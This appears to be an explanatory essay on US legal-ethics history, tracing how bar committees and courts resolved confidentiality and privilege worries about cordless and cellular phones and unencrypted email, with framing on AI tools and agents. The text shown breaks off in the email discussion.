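# How lawyers' confidentiality objections to email, outsourcing and cloud storage were settled, and what that predicts for AI agents

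## The duty of confidentiality and who decides which tools satisfy it

Lawyers in the United States owe every client a duty of confidentiality, which forbids them to reveal information about the client's matter. Over the past few decades they have begun handling that information with cordless telephones, email, outsourced document review, cloud storage and AI chatbots. Each change drew the objection that an eavesdropper or an employee of the service provider could now read it. Lawyers mostly ended up using the technology, but what made it acceptable differed from case to case. The newest technology is the AI agent, a system that plans steps and carries them out with tools such as email, files and web browsers, with little or no prompting in between. An agent acts on client information as well as holding it, so the older answers may not cover it.

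### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a lawyer "can" use a certain service may mean any of the following:

- May the lawyer use it without facing professional discipline? The duty of confidentiality governs this.
- Can an opponent in a lawsuit get hold of the material? This depends on attorney-client privilege, a rule of evidence that keeps confidential lawyer-client communications made for legal advice out of an opponent's reach. It also depends on the separate, more limited protection for work product, meaning material prepared for litigation.
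- Has the client, or a court order in the case, forbidden it?

The duty of confidentiality covers much more than privilege or work product. Under Missouri's version of the rule, the state Supreme Court's *Confidentiality of Information* (1985), the duty extends to all information relating to the representation, "whatever its source", while privilege and work product matter only where someone is trying to compel evidence. A bystander's remark to the lawyer about the case is therefore confidential. Even facts in the public record are covered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers' Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*.

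Privilege covers far less than the duty of confidentiality. *Safety in Numbers* (Masur, 1999) gives a standard formulation with four elements: a communication, between privileged persons, in confidence, for the purpose of legal assistance. Because privilege keeps evidence from a court, judges are traditionally told to read it narrowly. A client can also lose it by waiver, usually through disclosure to an outsider. Work-product protection is harder to waive, since courts generally find waiver only where the disclosure made the adversary more likely to see the material.

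A lawyer can therefore satisfy the duty of confidentiality and still lose the privilege. Suppose a lawyer in a contract dispute hires a public-relations consultant, binds the consultant to secrecy in writing, and passes on the client's frank account of what went wrong. The disclosure serves the client's case and the lawyer took sensible precautions, so the lawyer has probably not breached the duty. But if the opponent demands the account, a judge may well order the client to produce it, reasoning that the consultant was an outsider whose help the lawyer did not need to give legal advice. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended privilege to an accountant, but it likened the accountant to an interpreter between client and lawyer, a role few consultants fill.

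In *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession*, law professor and former appellate judge Steve Leben warns lawyers not to assume that resolving confidentiality also resolves waiver, privilege and work product. He cites *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in which Judge Jed Rakoff refused both privilege and work-product protection for a criminal defendant's independent use of the chatbot Claude. Because the ruling concerned a client's conduct, it did not decide what a lawyer may do.

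Court orders and client instructions can add restrictions beyond the ethics rules. In March 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, in *Morgan v. V2X*, ordered both sides of an employment lawsuit to stop uploading confidential information to consumer AI platforms. The plaintiff had no lawyer, so the order bound that side even though the ethics rules did not. Large companies also send their law firms guidelines that name permitted tools or forbid certain uses. Leben insists that such demands, however strict, do not raise what the ethics rules require of everyone else. That seems right, because otherwise the most cautious client would set the rule for all the others.

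### What Rule 1.6 requires

Most states base their confidentiality rule on the American Bar Association's model *Rule 1.6*. Paragraph (a) begins, "A lawyer shall not reveal information relating to the representation of a client", and then allows disclosure in three situations. The first is informed consent, which means the client agrees after the lawyer has explained the risks and alternatives. The second is implied authorization, which means that doing the client's work requires the disclosure. The third is a list of exceptions in paragraph (b), such as preventing a death, obeying a court order, or defending the lawyer against a claim by the client.

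Nothing on that list concerns technology. A lawyer who gives client information to a provider (the outside company that carries, stores or processes it) must therefore rely on consent or implied authorization, or argue that doing so did not "reveal" the information.

Implied authorization means a lawyer need not ask the client's permission for every step. Under the official comments to the rule, for example, a lawyer may concede a fact that nobody could properly dispute, and lawyers in one firm may discuss a client's matter among themselves unless the client has told them not to. It is less settled how far the principle applies to outside companies. Leben argues that it covers providers whose access is limited by law, contract and the nature of the service, and that recent guidance on AI has relied too heavily on consent. But Leben concedes that no formal opinion yet states this conclusion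 explicitly.

The model text does not define "reveal", so its meaning is also open to argument. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment saying that a lawyer "reveals" information by exposing it to a technological system where this creates a substantial risk of use inconsistent with the duty of confidentiality. The lawyer would have to consider whether the system retains the data or trains on it, how secure it is, and who else might have access. Knowing that a machine or provider was involved would not be enough to decide whether information had been revealed, so the lawyer would have to find out how the system works.

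Paragraph (c), which the ABA added in 2012, deals with accidents and intruders. A lawyer must make "reasonable efforts" to prevent inadvertent or unauthorized disclosure of client information and unauthorized access to it. This is a standard of conduct, and a leak does not prove a violation. If a thief breaks into a system that the lawyer had sensibly protected, the lawyer has complied. Comment 18 to the model rule, which North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) reproduces almost unchanged, lists five factors for judging whether efforts were reasonable:

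1. the sensitivity of the information;
2. the likelihood of disclosure if the lawyer adds no further safeguards;
3. the cost of further safeguards;
4. the difficulty of putting them in place;
5. the extent to which they would hamper the lawyer in representing clients, for instance by making important software too hard to use.

Whether a lawyer should move a client's files from ordinary email to an encrypted portal depends partly on what the files contain. For a note about a hearing date, the gain is so small that almost any inconvenience outweighs it. For the terms of an unannounced takeover, the lawyer would need a very good reason not to use the portal. Every technology carries some risk. As Leben points out, the likelihood factor concerns how much risk a particular safeguard would remove, rather than whether the technology is risky in general.

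The comment assigns no weights to the factors, so two careful lawyers can reach different conclusions on the same facts. Ethics committees could have given more guidance. Leben observes that the ABA's 2024 opinion on generative AI listed only four of the five factors, omitting cost. Leben also found no formal opinion that applies the cost and hampering factors to the choice between consumer and enterprise AI products. Consumer products come with standard public terms, while enterprise products come with negotiated business terms that typically limit training, retention and access. Leben is arguing for a permissive reading on behalf of small firms, and the comment does support the claim that cost counts, but that doesn't mean a cheap product satisfies the duty.

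Comment 19 covers information in transit. The lawyer must take reasonable precautions to keep it from unintended recipients, but needs no special security measures if the method of communication affords a "reasonable expectation of privacy", meaning a belief in privacy that the law treats as justified. The sensitivity of the information matters here too, as does any protection from a law or confidentiality agreement. Under both comments, the client can demand more security than the rule requires or give informed consent to less.

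### Rule 5.3 and outside help

Several rules besides Rule 1.6 protect client information. The State Bar of Michigan's *Safeguarding Client Data* includes those on competence, communication, safeguarding property and supervision. Of these, Model Rule 5.3, on supervising nonlawyers, matters most when an outside company is involved.

The rule applies to any nonlawyer whom a lawyer employs, retains or works with, and it has three parts. A firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance that nonlawyers will act compatibly with the lawyer's own obligations. A lawyer who directly supervises a nonlawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the nonlawyer acts compatibly with those obligations. Finally, a lawyer is responsible for a nonlawyer's conduct that would break the rules if a lawyer did it, but only when the lawyer ordered or knowingly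 ratified it, or was a manager or direct supervisor who learned of it in time to limit the damage and failed to act.

The comments to Rule 5.3 extend this to services outside the firm. Their examples include a company that maintains a document database, a print or scanning shop, and an internet service that stores client files. What counts as reasonable effort depends on the provider's experience and reputation, the nature of the work, the contractual terms protecting client information, and the law where the provider operates. If the client insists on a particular provider, the lawyer and client should ordinarily agree on which of them will monitor it.

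The drafters had human beings and their companies in mind, and the rule refers throughout to the conduct of a "person", so it fits software awkwardly. The State Bar of California's draft comment to its own Rule 5.3 would require lawyers to instruct and supervise nonlawyer assistants in their use of technology, including AI. This treats AI as a tool that assistants use rather than as an assistant.

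### Who decides, and with what force

The ABA's Model Rules bind lawyers only where a state adopts them, normally through its highest court. A lawyer who breaks the state's rules risks discipline ranging from a reprimand to loss of the license to practice. Courts adopt much of the ABA's wording but not all of it. North Dakota *requires* a lawyer to reveal information to prevent a reasonably certain death, where the model only permits it. Missouri prints the five factors as Comment 15. Under the Model Rules, comments guide interpretation but only the text of each rule is authoritative, so the five factors, though central to disputes over technology, are guidance on what "reasonable efforts" means.

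An ethics opinion, which is a bar committee's published view of what the rules require, has less authority still and is usually advisory. The opening footnote of the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 483* bases the opinion on the Model Rules as they stood in August 2018 and defers to the laws, court rules and opinions of each jurisdiction. State committees interpret their own state's rules, so their opinions are closer to the lawyer's actual obligations, but they do not usually bind a court either. Some opinions never get past the draft stage. The Florida Bar's opinion on AI agents, which *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) covered in December, is still a proposal.

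Opinions nonetheless carry more practical weight than their formal status suggests. A lawyer choosing an email system needs an answer now, and a court may not rule on the question for years, if ever. Following a published opinion is also good evidence of reasonable effort. An opinion can also lead to a change in the rules' official comments. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for its rules committee includes an ABA proposal, drawn from a 2021 ABA ethics opinion, to amend a comment to Rule 1.6 so that a bad online review does not permit a lawyer to reveal client information in reply. Law360's *ABA To Assess Aggressive BigLaw Campus Recruitment* reported that the ABA's delegates approved clarifications on client confidentiality in August 2026. The change will apply to Colorado's lawyers only if Colorado's court adopts it.

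Formal rule changes are slow, as California shows. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider adding the Bar's AI guidance to the rules, and to consider AI agents too. A committee drafted amendments, took public comments until May 2026, revised the drafts in June, and opened a second comment period that ran to August 6.

Meanwhile the legislature acted on its own by passing Senate Bill 574, which the governor has signed and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike an ethics opinion, the statute will bind lawyers whether or not the profession agrees with it. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) describes the bill as barring lawyers from entering confidential or other nonpublic information into a generative AI system. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* describes a much narrower ban, on entering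 such information into *public* AI systems. The difference matters a good deal to a firm with an enterprise contract.

Judges, not bar committees, decide whether privilege and work-product protection apply. Masur stressed this in 1999, when committees had been issuing views on email for years but no reported case had addressed how sending a message over the internet affected privilege. A judge may find an ethics opinion persuasive, but the opinion addresses how a careful lawyer should behave, not what evidence a court should hear. Clients can also set binding terms, but only for their own matters.

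### Six kinds of settlement

An objection to a new technology can end in several ways, often in combination.

- A technical fix changes the technology so that the stranger can no longer read the information. Encryption is the usual example.
- A reasonable-care standard accepts that some risk will remain and requires sensible precautions against it, as Rule 1.6(c) does.
- An analogy to an accepted practice treats the new technology as no riskier than one that lawyers already use. In the 1990s, Masur recounts, email's defenders likened it to the telephone, the fax and the post, and steered away from comparisons with cellular phones and radio.
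- A contract binds the provider to secrecy and limits what it may do with the information.
- A statute changes the legal position directly. New York provided in 1997 that a privileged communication does not lose that status solely because it travels electronically, or because people needed to deliver it may have access to its content.
- Client consent lets the person whose secret it is accept the risk.

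These six do not all serve the same purpose. Consent can make a lawyer's use of a tool proper under Rule 1.6, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge will uphold the privilege. New York's statute protects the privilege, within limits, but doesn't change the lawyer's duty to take precautions. A contract helps to show reasonable efforts and can meet a client's or a court's conditions, provided that the provider keeps its promises. An analogy is the easiest of the six to use, since nobody has to build, sign or enact anything, but it is only as good as the facts behind it. The year the ABA's committee published its opinion, Masur accused it of getting those facts wrong about email.

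## Cordless and mobile telephones

Email's defenders had good reason to avoid comparing it with cellular phones. In the early 1990s, several bar committees told lawyers to keep client secrets off cordless and cellular telephones, or at least to warn the client first. The committees largely accepted the objection that a stranger could listen in. Lawyers now routinely talk to clients on mobile phones. Federal law, the handsets and lawyers' habits all changed within about fifteen years, so it is hard to say which change settled the objection. The dates are evidence against the simplest explanation, that Congress settled it by making the eavesdropping illegal.

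### How a scanner picked up the call

A cordless phone sent the caller's voice by radio from the handset to a base unit, which passed it on to the telephone line. The Nebraska Attorney General (1992) explained that nobody could intercept an ordinary call "without breaking into the line", whereas radio signals are by nature open to interception. The North Carolina State Bar noted in 1995 that a standard AM radio could pick up a cordless call. People also listened in by accident. *Confidential Communication?* (McNeil and Henry, 1997) mentioned neighbors whose cordless phones shared a frequency, so that one could hear the other's conversation.

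Cellular calls were somewhat harder to follow because the phone transmitted to one of several "cells" in an area. As the caller moved, both the cell and the frequency changed, so an eavesdropper might lose the conversation. But early cellular phones were analog, which means that the radio signal carried the sound of the voice without any coding, and a receiver tuned to the right frequency could play it. In *US v. Carr*, a 1992 case, a federal court observed that relatively inexpensive scanners, which are radios that run through frequencies until they find someone talking, could receive these frequencies, and that ordinary television sets sometimes could too.

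By 1994 nearly 20 million people owned cellular phones, up from about 200,000 in 1985, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 1994-11* (1994). Many of the people who listened in on calls were hobbyists, the committee wrote, but others picked out conversations that might interest a litigant or a business competitor and tried to sell them. A lawyer who discussed a settlement figure on a car phone therefore risked having an eavesdropper try to sell it to the other side.

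### What the courts had decided

The leading decision was the Eighth Circuit's *Tyler v. Berodt* (1989). Scott Tyler and his family, who lived in Iowa, sued the neighbors and law enforcement officers who had intercepted their cordless calls, and lost. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects a conversation only if the speaker has a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the courts held that cordless callers had none. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in early 1990, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *3 Rings for Privacy*.

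Federal wiretap law did not help cordless callers either. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which updated the wiretap statute, made it a crime to intentionally intercept cellular calls but expressly excluded the radio link between a cordless handset and its base. When a criminal defendant argued in 1992 that the wiretap statute should have kept his cordless calls out of evidence, the Fifth Circuit replied that every court to consider the argument had rejected it. The New York City committee listed nine state and federal decisions that denied cordless callers a reasonable expectation of privacy.

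Courts disagreed about whether cellular calls were private. McNeil and Henry cite a Georgia appeals court that found no justified expectation of privacy because the phones sent out radio waves "for anyone to hear". They also cite a federal court in Hawaii that relied on the 1986 Act to give cellular calls the same protection as landline calls.

The cordless decisions mostly concerned what the police could listen to and use, and they did not decide whether a client who called a lawyer on a cordless phone lost the privilege. But a court that found no reasonable expectation of privacy in such a call could easily have concluded that it was not made in confidence, and so was not privileged. The bar committees that now had to advise lawyers recognized this risk.

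### What the committees told lawyers

An Illinois State Bar Association committee addressed mobile phones early, in *Opinion No. 90-07* (1990). *Cellular Communications and Confidentiality* (Cottam, 1992) quotes the two questions the committee considered, which were whether a lawyer broke the conduct rules by using a mobile phone for confidential conversations and what the lawyer had to ask the client. In *Opinion No. 96-10* (1996), the committee summarized its earlier opinion as saying that lawyers should not discuss confidential matters on cordless or mobile phones that were easy to intercept, and that a lawyer who did talk to a client on one should explain the risk.

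The Washington State Bar Association took a similar position on cordless phones in 1991. The lawyer had to tell the client that the conversation might not be confidential and offer to hold it at a more secure time and place. In *Advisory Opinion 1607*, however, the bar's committee decided that a fax was more like a letter than like a cordless call, because a lawyer using a fax machine could take protective measures.

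The Massachusetts Bar Association's *Opinion No. 94-5* (1994) gave the strictest advice. A law firm had asked to use cellular phones, arguing that there was almost no risk that anyone with an interest in the matter would overhear, especially since many of the calls would take place in thinly populated areas. The committee told lawyers not to discuss confidential information on a cellular phone if there was "any nontrivial risk" of a third party overhearing, whether or not that person had any connection with the matter. Lawyers could take that risk only with the client's consent, after fully disclosing the danger.

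That is a more demanding test than reasonable care. The committee also admitted that it lacked the latest scientific knowledge and could not say which risks were trivial. It left lawyers to find out for themselves and told them to resolve doubts in favor of secrecy. Its legal support was also weaker than it looked. It cited *Tyler v. Berodt* as showing that cellular callers had no reasonable expectation of privacy, but the Tylers had been using a cordless phone, which the wiretap statute did not then cover. The statute had protected cellular calls for eight years by the time the committee wrote.

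The New York City committee was milder. It told lawyers to be "circumspect and discreet", to avoid revealing confidences as far as reasonably possible, and to consider scrambling or encryption that would make a call no easier to intercept than a landline call. It also said lawyers should alert a client who started confiding without realizing that the lawyer was on a cellular phone, or who was using one while the lawyer was on a secure line. Checking voicemail from a cellular phone could also broadcast a client's detailed message.

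The record for the other states is patchier. Masur writes that ethics boards in New Hampshire, Massachusetts and New York City said a cellular call would not keep the privilege. This overstates at least the Massachusetts and New York City opinions. The Massachusetts opinion concerned the duty of confidentiality, and New York City's committee expressly declined to say whether a lawyer's expectation of privacy on a portable phone was reasonable. The New Hampshire board may also have been more guarded than Masur suggests. New York City's committee supported its advice by citing an Iowa opinion, No. 90-44 of 1991, but McNeil and Henry attribute the same number and year to Washington State.

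The Colorado Bar Association's ethics committee took a different approach in its *CBA Ethics Committee Opinion* (1993), known as Opinion 90, which dates from November 1992. The committee agreed that cordless phones, cellular phones, fax machines and modems were all easier to intercept than older means of communication. But it started from the lawyer's duty to protect confidential conversations, including sensitive ones that fall outside the privilege, and concluded that "a lawyer must exercise reasonable care when selecting and using communications devices". The committee made this duty independent of the device because nobody could predict how people would send or intercept messages in the future.

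A lawyer with a cellular phone in 1992 might have found this rule less useful than a plain yes or no, but it had the advantage of not depending on what scanners could do that year. In 1995, North Carolina's committee relied on Opinion 90 and compared telephone calls to waste paper, which lawyers need not shred if their procedures effectively minimize the risk of disclosure. Similarly, lawyers did not have to use an infallibly secure telephone, but they did have to choose the means of communication with reasonable care in the circumstances and warn the other parties if someone might be able to intercept the communication.

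### Making the eavesdropping a crime

In 1994 Congress removed the exception for cordless phones, making it a federal crime to intercept a cordless call intentionally, as it already was for cellular calls. Congress had also banned the manufacture and sale of scanners that could receive cellular calls. On the evidence question, California provided that a lawyer-client communication does not lack confidentiality solely because it travels by cellular phone or other electronic means. In 1997 McNeil and Henry knew of no other state that had done this for cellular calls.

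Several writers on legal ethics then argued that if listening in was a crime, it could not cost the client the privilege. The wiretap statute gave them some support, since it provides that an "otherwise privileged" communication does not lose that status through interception. But the word "otherwise" means that the client must still show that the call was confidential to begin with, and the critics said that it was not. McNeil and Henry found the argument persuasive but knew of no court that had ruled on it, and they advised cautious lawyers to treat wireless calls as unprivileged.

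Criminal penalties for interception did not fully address a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, because prosecuting a rival who overhears a takeover plan does not make the rival forget it. Leonard, in *The High-Tech Legal Practice*, compared relying on a criminal statute to driving through an intersection with eyes closed because one has the right of way. He was writing about email, but the comparison fits radio even better, since a hobbyist with a scanner left no trace and was unlikely to be caught. Despite the ban on scanner sales, North Carolina's committee pointed out in 1995, someone could modify a regular scanner, sold in most electronics stores, to pick up cellular calls.

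The history of cellular phones suggests that making interception a crime did not reassure the committees. Intercepting a cellular call had been a federal crime since 1986, yet the warnings from Illinois, Massachusetts and New York City all came later. New York City's committee mentioned the crime in the same sentence that called the phones easy to intercept. Warnings about cordless phones also came after intercepting those calls became a federal crime in 1994. North Carolina issued one in July 1995, and that December the State Bar of Arizona advised lawyers to avoid sensitive discussions on a portable phone, just as they would in a crowded restaurant.

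### Digital handsets

Technical remedies had been discussed throughout. The Fifth Circuit acknowledged in 1992 that improved cordless technology might one day support a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Massachusetts committee said that lawyers would have to investigate scramblers as they became available. Most callers eventually got digital phones, which send the voice as coded data, often encrypted, so an ordinary analog scanner cannot play it as speech. McNeil and Henry observed in 1997 that the newer digital cellular phones were harder to intercept than standard ones.

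In January 1999, Minnesota's Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board issued Opinion 19, which lists "digital cordless or cellular phones" with mail and corded telephones as methods of communication generally considered secure. The board reasoned that interception takes intent, expertise and a violation of federal law. The 1986 and 1994 statutes had made it illegal to intercept analog wireless calls too, but intercepting digital calls also required expertise, and the board approved only digital wireless phones. It described its position as the prevalent view among other states and technology experts.

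Two months later the ABA's ethics committee approved unencrypted email in Formal Opinion 99-413, partly because intercepting it was illegal. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Committee on Ethics* points out that in the same opinion the committee declined to take a position on cellular and cordless phones. Intercepting calls on those phones was by then just as illegal, which suggests that illegality alone was not enough, though the committee may simply have regarded phones as a separate subject. More than four years after the cordless amendment, the ABA had still not told lawyers that these phones were safe to use.

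Delaware's committee did so for cell phones in 2001, except where the lawyer had reason to expect interception. New York Legal Ethics' *Ethics Opinions from Other Jurisdictions* quotes the committee as explaining, in part, that it had become "commonplace" for attorneys to hold wireless conversations, often about client confidences. The committee also noted that other jurisdictions still urged caution. Privilege remained less certain for longer. *Calling Up Dangers to Privilege*, an article by the law firm Sherin and Lodgen that cites a 2007 case, still described the expectation of privacy on mobile phones as developing.

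### How the warnings lapsed

Only Illinois appears to have formally withdrawn its warning. The state bar's website marks Opinion 90-07 "Withdrawn", without a date or a reason. The bar probably withdrew it during its 2009–2010 review of all its ethics opinions. The Illinois Bar Journal's *ISBA ethics opinions* (2010) reports that the reviewers found some opinions unnecessary because the underlying issue had disappeared. But the review left the warning in at least one other opinion. In May 2010 the bar's governors affirmed the Illinois State Bar Association's *Opinion No. 94-11* (1994), on a telephone legal-advice service, which repeats the old warning that cellular callers have no reasonable expectation of privacy and may lose the privilege.

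The Massachusetts and New York City opinions are still on their associations' websites with no notice of withdrawal. As written, the 1994 Massachusetts opinion still requires client consent for any nontrivial risk, though the risk with a modern phone may well fall below that level. Colorado revised Opinion 90 but kept its central rule. Luce (2017), in *ABA Issues Updated E-mail Guidance*, called the references to cordless phones and modems "downright quaint" but praised the revisers for keeping the conclusion that lawyers must take reasonable care whatever the technology. The Colorado Bar Association's *Ethics Handbook* dates the amendment to July 2018.

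The move to digital phones therefore seems to have been the main reason the objection was settled. The committees kept issuing warnings for years after interception became a crime, and when Minnesota's board finally approved wireless phones, it specified digital ones. Habit must have helped, as Delaware's reasoning suggests, and the two effects cannot be fully separated, because digital phones spread in the same years that mobile calls became routine. But lawyers already used cellular phones heavily while the warnings were still coming out, so popularity alone had not been enough. The statutes helped mainly with privilege, which California's express provision protected more firmly than federal law did.

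## Unencrypted email

Bar committees accepted email much faster than they had accepted cellular phones. In January 1995 South Carolina's committee told lawyers that discussing a client's affairs by email could break the rules unless the client had expressly agreed. It reversed its position in June 1997, and by March 1999 the ABA had approved unencrypted email for most purposes. The messages were no harder for an outsider to read in 1999 than in 1995, so a technical fix cannot explain the change.

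An email travels as small pieces called packets. Routers belonging to various companies pass the packets along to the recipient's mail system, which reassembles them. Anyone who collects all the packets of an unencrypted email can read it. This could be an employee of a company that carries the email, or an outsider who breaks into a machine along the way and installs a "sniffer", a program that copies passing traffic.

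### How the committees reversed themselves

The South Carolina Bar's *Ethics Advisory Opinion 94-27* considered a lawyer's plan to run a law office through online services and advise people across the country. The committee objected that the services' operators could gain access to everything on them. It found no authority on the point, so it relied on cellular phone opinions from Massachusetts, New York City and New Hampshire. It concluded that communicating with clients this way might violate Rule 1.6 unless the lawyer had an express waiver or "certainty" that messages would stay confidential, which no telephone line could have provided either.

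Iowa's ethics board took a similar line in Opinion 96-1, of August 1996. Critics had asked the board to drop an earlier encryption requirement, arguing that the internet was no riskier than a telephone wire or Federal Express. The board rejected the comparison, replying that "The question is whether it is risky, and how risky". To email sensitive material, lawyers needed either the client's written acknowledgment of the risk and consent to it, or protection such as encryption or a password. Hricik and Falkingham (2005), in *Lawyers Still Worry Too Much About Transmitting E-Mail Over the Internet*, point out that some of the board's evidence was irrelevant. The board had cited credit card companies' doubts about verifying who was using a card online, which concerned identity rather than secrecy. But the board was right that the risks of telephones and couriers did not make email safe.

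The Illinois State Bar Association rejected both opinions in its Opinion 96-10. The association's website dates the opinion to May 1996, but other sources give May 16, 1997, and the opinion discusses the Iowa decision of August 1996 and an article from February 1997. The Illinois committee found a consensus in the literature that intercepting email was illegal and no easier than intercepting an ordinary telephone call. It distinguished email from the mobile phones it had warned against in 1990, because email traveled through telephone lines and intermediate computers instead of over the open air. Lawyers therefore did not need encryption or specific client consent to use email, unless a matter was too sensitive to discuss even on an ordinary telephone.

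A month later, the South Carolina Bar issued *Ethics Advisory Opinion 97-08*, after its technology committee asked its ethics committee to look again. The ethics committee said that email had become "commonplace" and that "improvements in technology and changes in the law" now gave lawyers reasonable certainty. Masur noticed that neither reason was sound, because the committee never described the improvements, and the legal change it relied on, the 1994 amendment to the wiretap statute, came before the 1995 opinion. That leaves the growth in email use as the only new fact.

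In the opinion, the committee gave the illegality of intercepting email as a reason for approving email. Yet it acknowledged that at least five other committees had denied confidential status to cellular calls even though intercepting them was illegal, and it warned lawyers that cordless phones were still easy to overhear despite the change in the statute.

Committees in Vermont, North Dakota, Alaska, New York State and Ohio also approved unencrypted email. In February 1998 the D.C. Bar's *Transmission of Confidential Information by Electronic Mail* listed three things the early opinions had overlooked: every method of communication is open to some interception, packets are very hard to collect and reassemble in transit, and federal law forbids the attempt. But Pennsylvania required client consent in 1997, as did Tennessee in 1998. Iowa softened its rule in 1997 but still required a written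 acknowledgment from the client.

### What Opinion 99-413 rested on

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 99-413 on March 10, 1999, when most of the argument was over. Charles Luce writes in *ABA Issues Updated E-mail Guidance* that the opinion mattered more for its authority than for its conclusion, because the ABA wrote the Model Rules. Steve Leben now uses the opinion in the debate over AI.

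The committee began from the rule that a lawyer must choose a method of communication that affords a reasonable expectation of privacy. It then compared email with mail, telephone and fax, as the Energy Bar Association reported in 2000. Letters go missing, and carriers often reserve the right to open packages. Telephone companies may monitor calls in some circumstances, and eavesdroppers can tap the line. Faxes go to wrong numbers or lie in a mail room where anyone can pick them up. Lawyers may still use all three, so the committee reasoned that a method that is no riskier must be acceptable too.

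The committee applied this test to four kinds of email. A message sent directly from one modem to another resembled a fax, and tapping it took more skill than tapping a voice call. Mail on a company's private system could reach the wrong colleague, but so could a fax. Operators could inspect messages sent through a commercial service such as America Online, or across the internet, and hackers or dishonest employees might intercept them. The committee answered that interception took considerable technical skill, particularly once the message had been split into packets, and that the law restricted what the operators could do.

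That law was the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which prohibits outsiders from intercepting email as well as cellular calls. A provider's staff may look at messages in the course of their work only when this is "a necessary incident" to running the service or protects the provider's rights or property. The Act also prohibits outsiders from breaking into stored email, and companies that offer email to the public from disclosing it except in listed circumstances.

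The ABA qualified its approval for information "so highly sensitive that extraordinary measures to protect the transmission are warranted" (quoted in Spahn, 2000). For such information, the lawyer should discuss the method of transmission with the client and follow the client's instructions, which might mean using a courier. The ABA thus kept Iowa's consultation requirement but limited it to a small class of messages.

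The Massachusetts Bar Association's *Opinion No. 00-1* (2000) shows how far the standard had moved. The association's 1994 opinion on cellular phones had required client consent for any nontrivial risk, but in 2000 its committee asked whether the risk was unreasonable. The committee accepted that unencrypted email carried "a small, but genuine risk of interception" but approved it, with exceptions for particularly sensitive information and for clients who instructed otherwise. A genuine risk is surely nontrivial, so the 1994 test would have required client consent.

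### Masur's critique

The ABA committee's account of the internet appalled Masur, who had worked in the computer industry for eight years before law school. The committee had stated, without citing anything, that each message takes a "random" route, which would make it very difficult for an eavesdropper to consistently intercept more than a segment. Masur asked how a message could ever arrive if its route were random. Routers choose the path they calculate to be most efficient. Engineers call this dynamic routing, and he thought lawyers had garbled the term as they repeated it to one another.

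He tested this by tracing the path from his home computer to three others on six occasions in September and October 1999. The transcontinental path hardly changed over 24 hours, and at least half of its routers were the same a month later. The sample was very small, but it was enough to refute the claim that the path is "random". More importantly, every route begins at the sender's mail system and ends at the recipient's, so an eavesdropper near either end doesn't need to guess the path.

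Masur also attacked the comparison with landlines. Office networks of the time sent each message to every machine, and each machine ignored messages meant for others unless someone reprogrammed it to read them. He thought this was more like radio than a telephone wire. While repairing a client's network, he once recorded all its traffic for fifteen seconds and happened to capture the company president's email password. An eavesdropper on a telephone call has to listen to it, whereas a program can search captured email for a name. Email also leaves copies that may survive for years in backups.

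*Wiretapping the Net*, an article on the problems of internet surveillance, offers technical support for the ABA's argument. It describes packet networks as "inherently much harder to monitor than conventional phone lines". That description fits email in transit between the two ends, where the ABA's argument was strongest. The D.C. committee had handled the issue better a year earlier. It conceded that email was more vulnerable at the two ends and argued only that the risk there was not appreciably greater than the risk from a telephone company's employees. The ABA could have reached the same conclusion without its mistake about routing.

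Masur's second objection was that the argument from illegality was circular. As with wireless calls, the Act preserves privilege only for communications that were confidential to begin with. If a lawyer and client talk on a line they know their opponent has tapped, the tap may be a crime, but they can hardly claim to have expected privacy. Masur added that a legislature might ban a practice because it is common.

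This argument is persuasive about privilege but weaker against the ABA, whose opinion concerned the duty of confidentiality. Legal protection is relevant to that duty because criminal penalties deter some people, and the official comments to Rule 1.6 later listed it as a factor. But it could be only a small part of the case for allowing unencrypted email, as the cellular phone warnings had shown, and it did least to address the original worry about operators. Harris (1999), in *E-mail Privacy*, pointed out that an administrator who reviews messages to keep a system running is not "intercepting" anything, and may have no contract with either the sender or the recipient.

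The third complaint was that the committees were quoting one another instead of consulting engineers. Masur found that whenever the ABA committee cited a source for a technical statement, the source was a law journal article. The Illinois committee relied on three articles, one of them by David Hricik. South Carolina's committee cited the Illinois opinion, and the D.C. committee took its definitions from Vermont and its description of the internet from North Dakota. The D.C. committee also listed Colorado's Opinion 90 among those that found electronic transmission improper, though that opinion had only required reasonable care. Hricik and Falkingham note that Ohio, Pennsylvania and the ABA cited Hricik's articles too. The dozen committees that agreed had therefore made far fewer than a dozen independent judgments.

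### Hricik's defense and its critics

Hricik, a law professor, argued in 1998 that lawyers worried too much about email. In 2005, he and Amy Falkingham, a law student, gave a fuller account of the technology. They explained that an attacker trying to read messages from a router in the middle of the internet would have to break in and replace its basic software, which is far harder than planting a sniffer on an office network. The attacker would then have to pick one lawyer's messages out of an enormous volume of traffic, and might still get only part of each.

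They also considered what an attacker would gain. A thief who wanted money would do better to look for credit card numbers. A stolen draft brief would interest hardly anyone but opposing counsel, and many states barred lawyers from using confidential material from an unauthorized source. They conceded that an email about a planned takeover would be worth stealing.

The article's evidence on routing supports Masur more than its conclusion suggests. The article cites research finding that about 10% of commercial internet routes lasted a few hours or less, which implies that the great majority lasted longer. It also accepts that the routers at each end handle the whole message, but its conclusion still refers to "the random routing".

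Their best evidence was practical experience. Lawyers had sent vast numbers of unencrypted messages, yet Hricik and Falkingham found no reported case of a third party capturing email from a router, and the major insurers told them that no claim had arisen from an intercepted email. If interception had often harmed clients, some of them would probably have found out and sued, so the record supports the claim that such harm was uncommon. That is most of what lawyers must show under a reasonable-care standard. The record doesn't prove that interception itself was rare, because someone who copies a message leaves the original in place and the victim may never know.

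Hricik and Falkingham also had a good reply to the objection about operators. FedEx's standard terms allowed it to open and inspect any package, yet no lawyer asked for a client's informed consent before using FedEx. If an operator's limited right to look at email required consent, FedEx's broader right did too.

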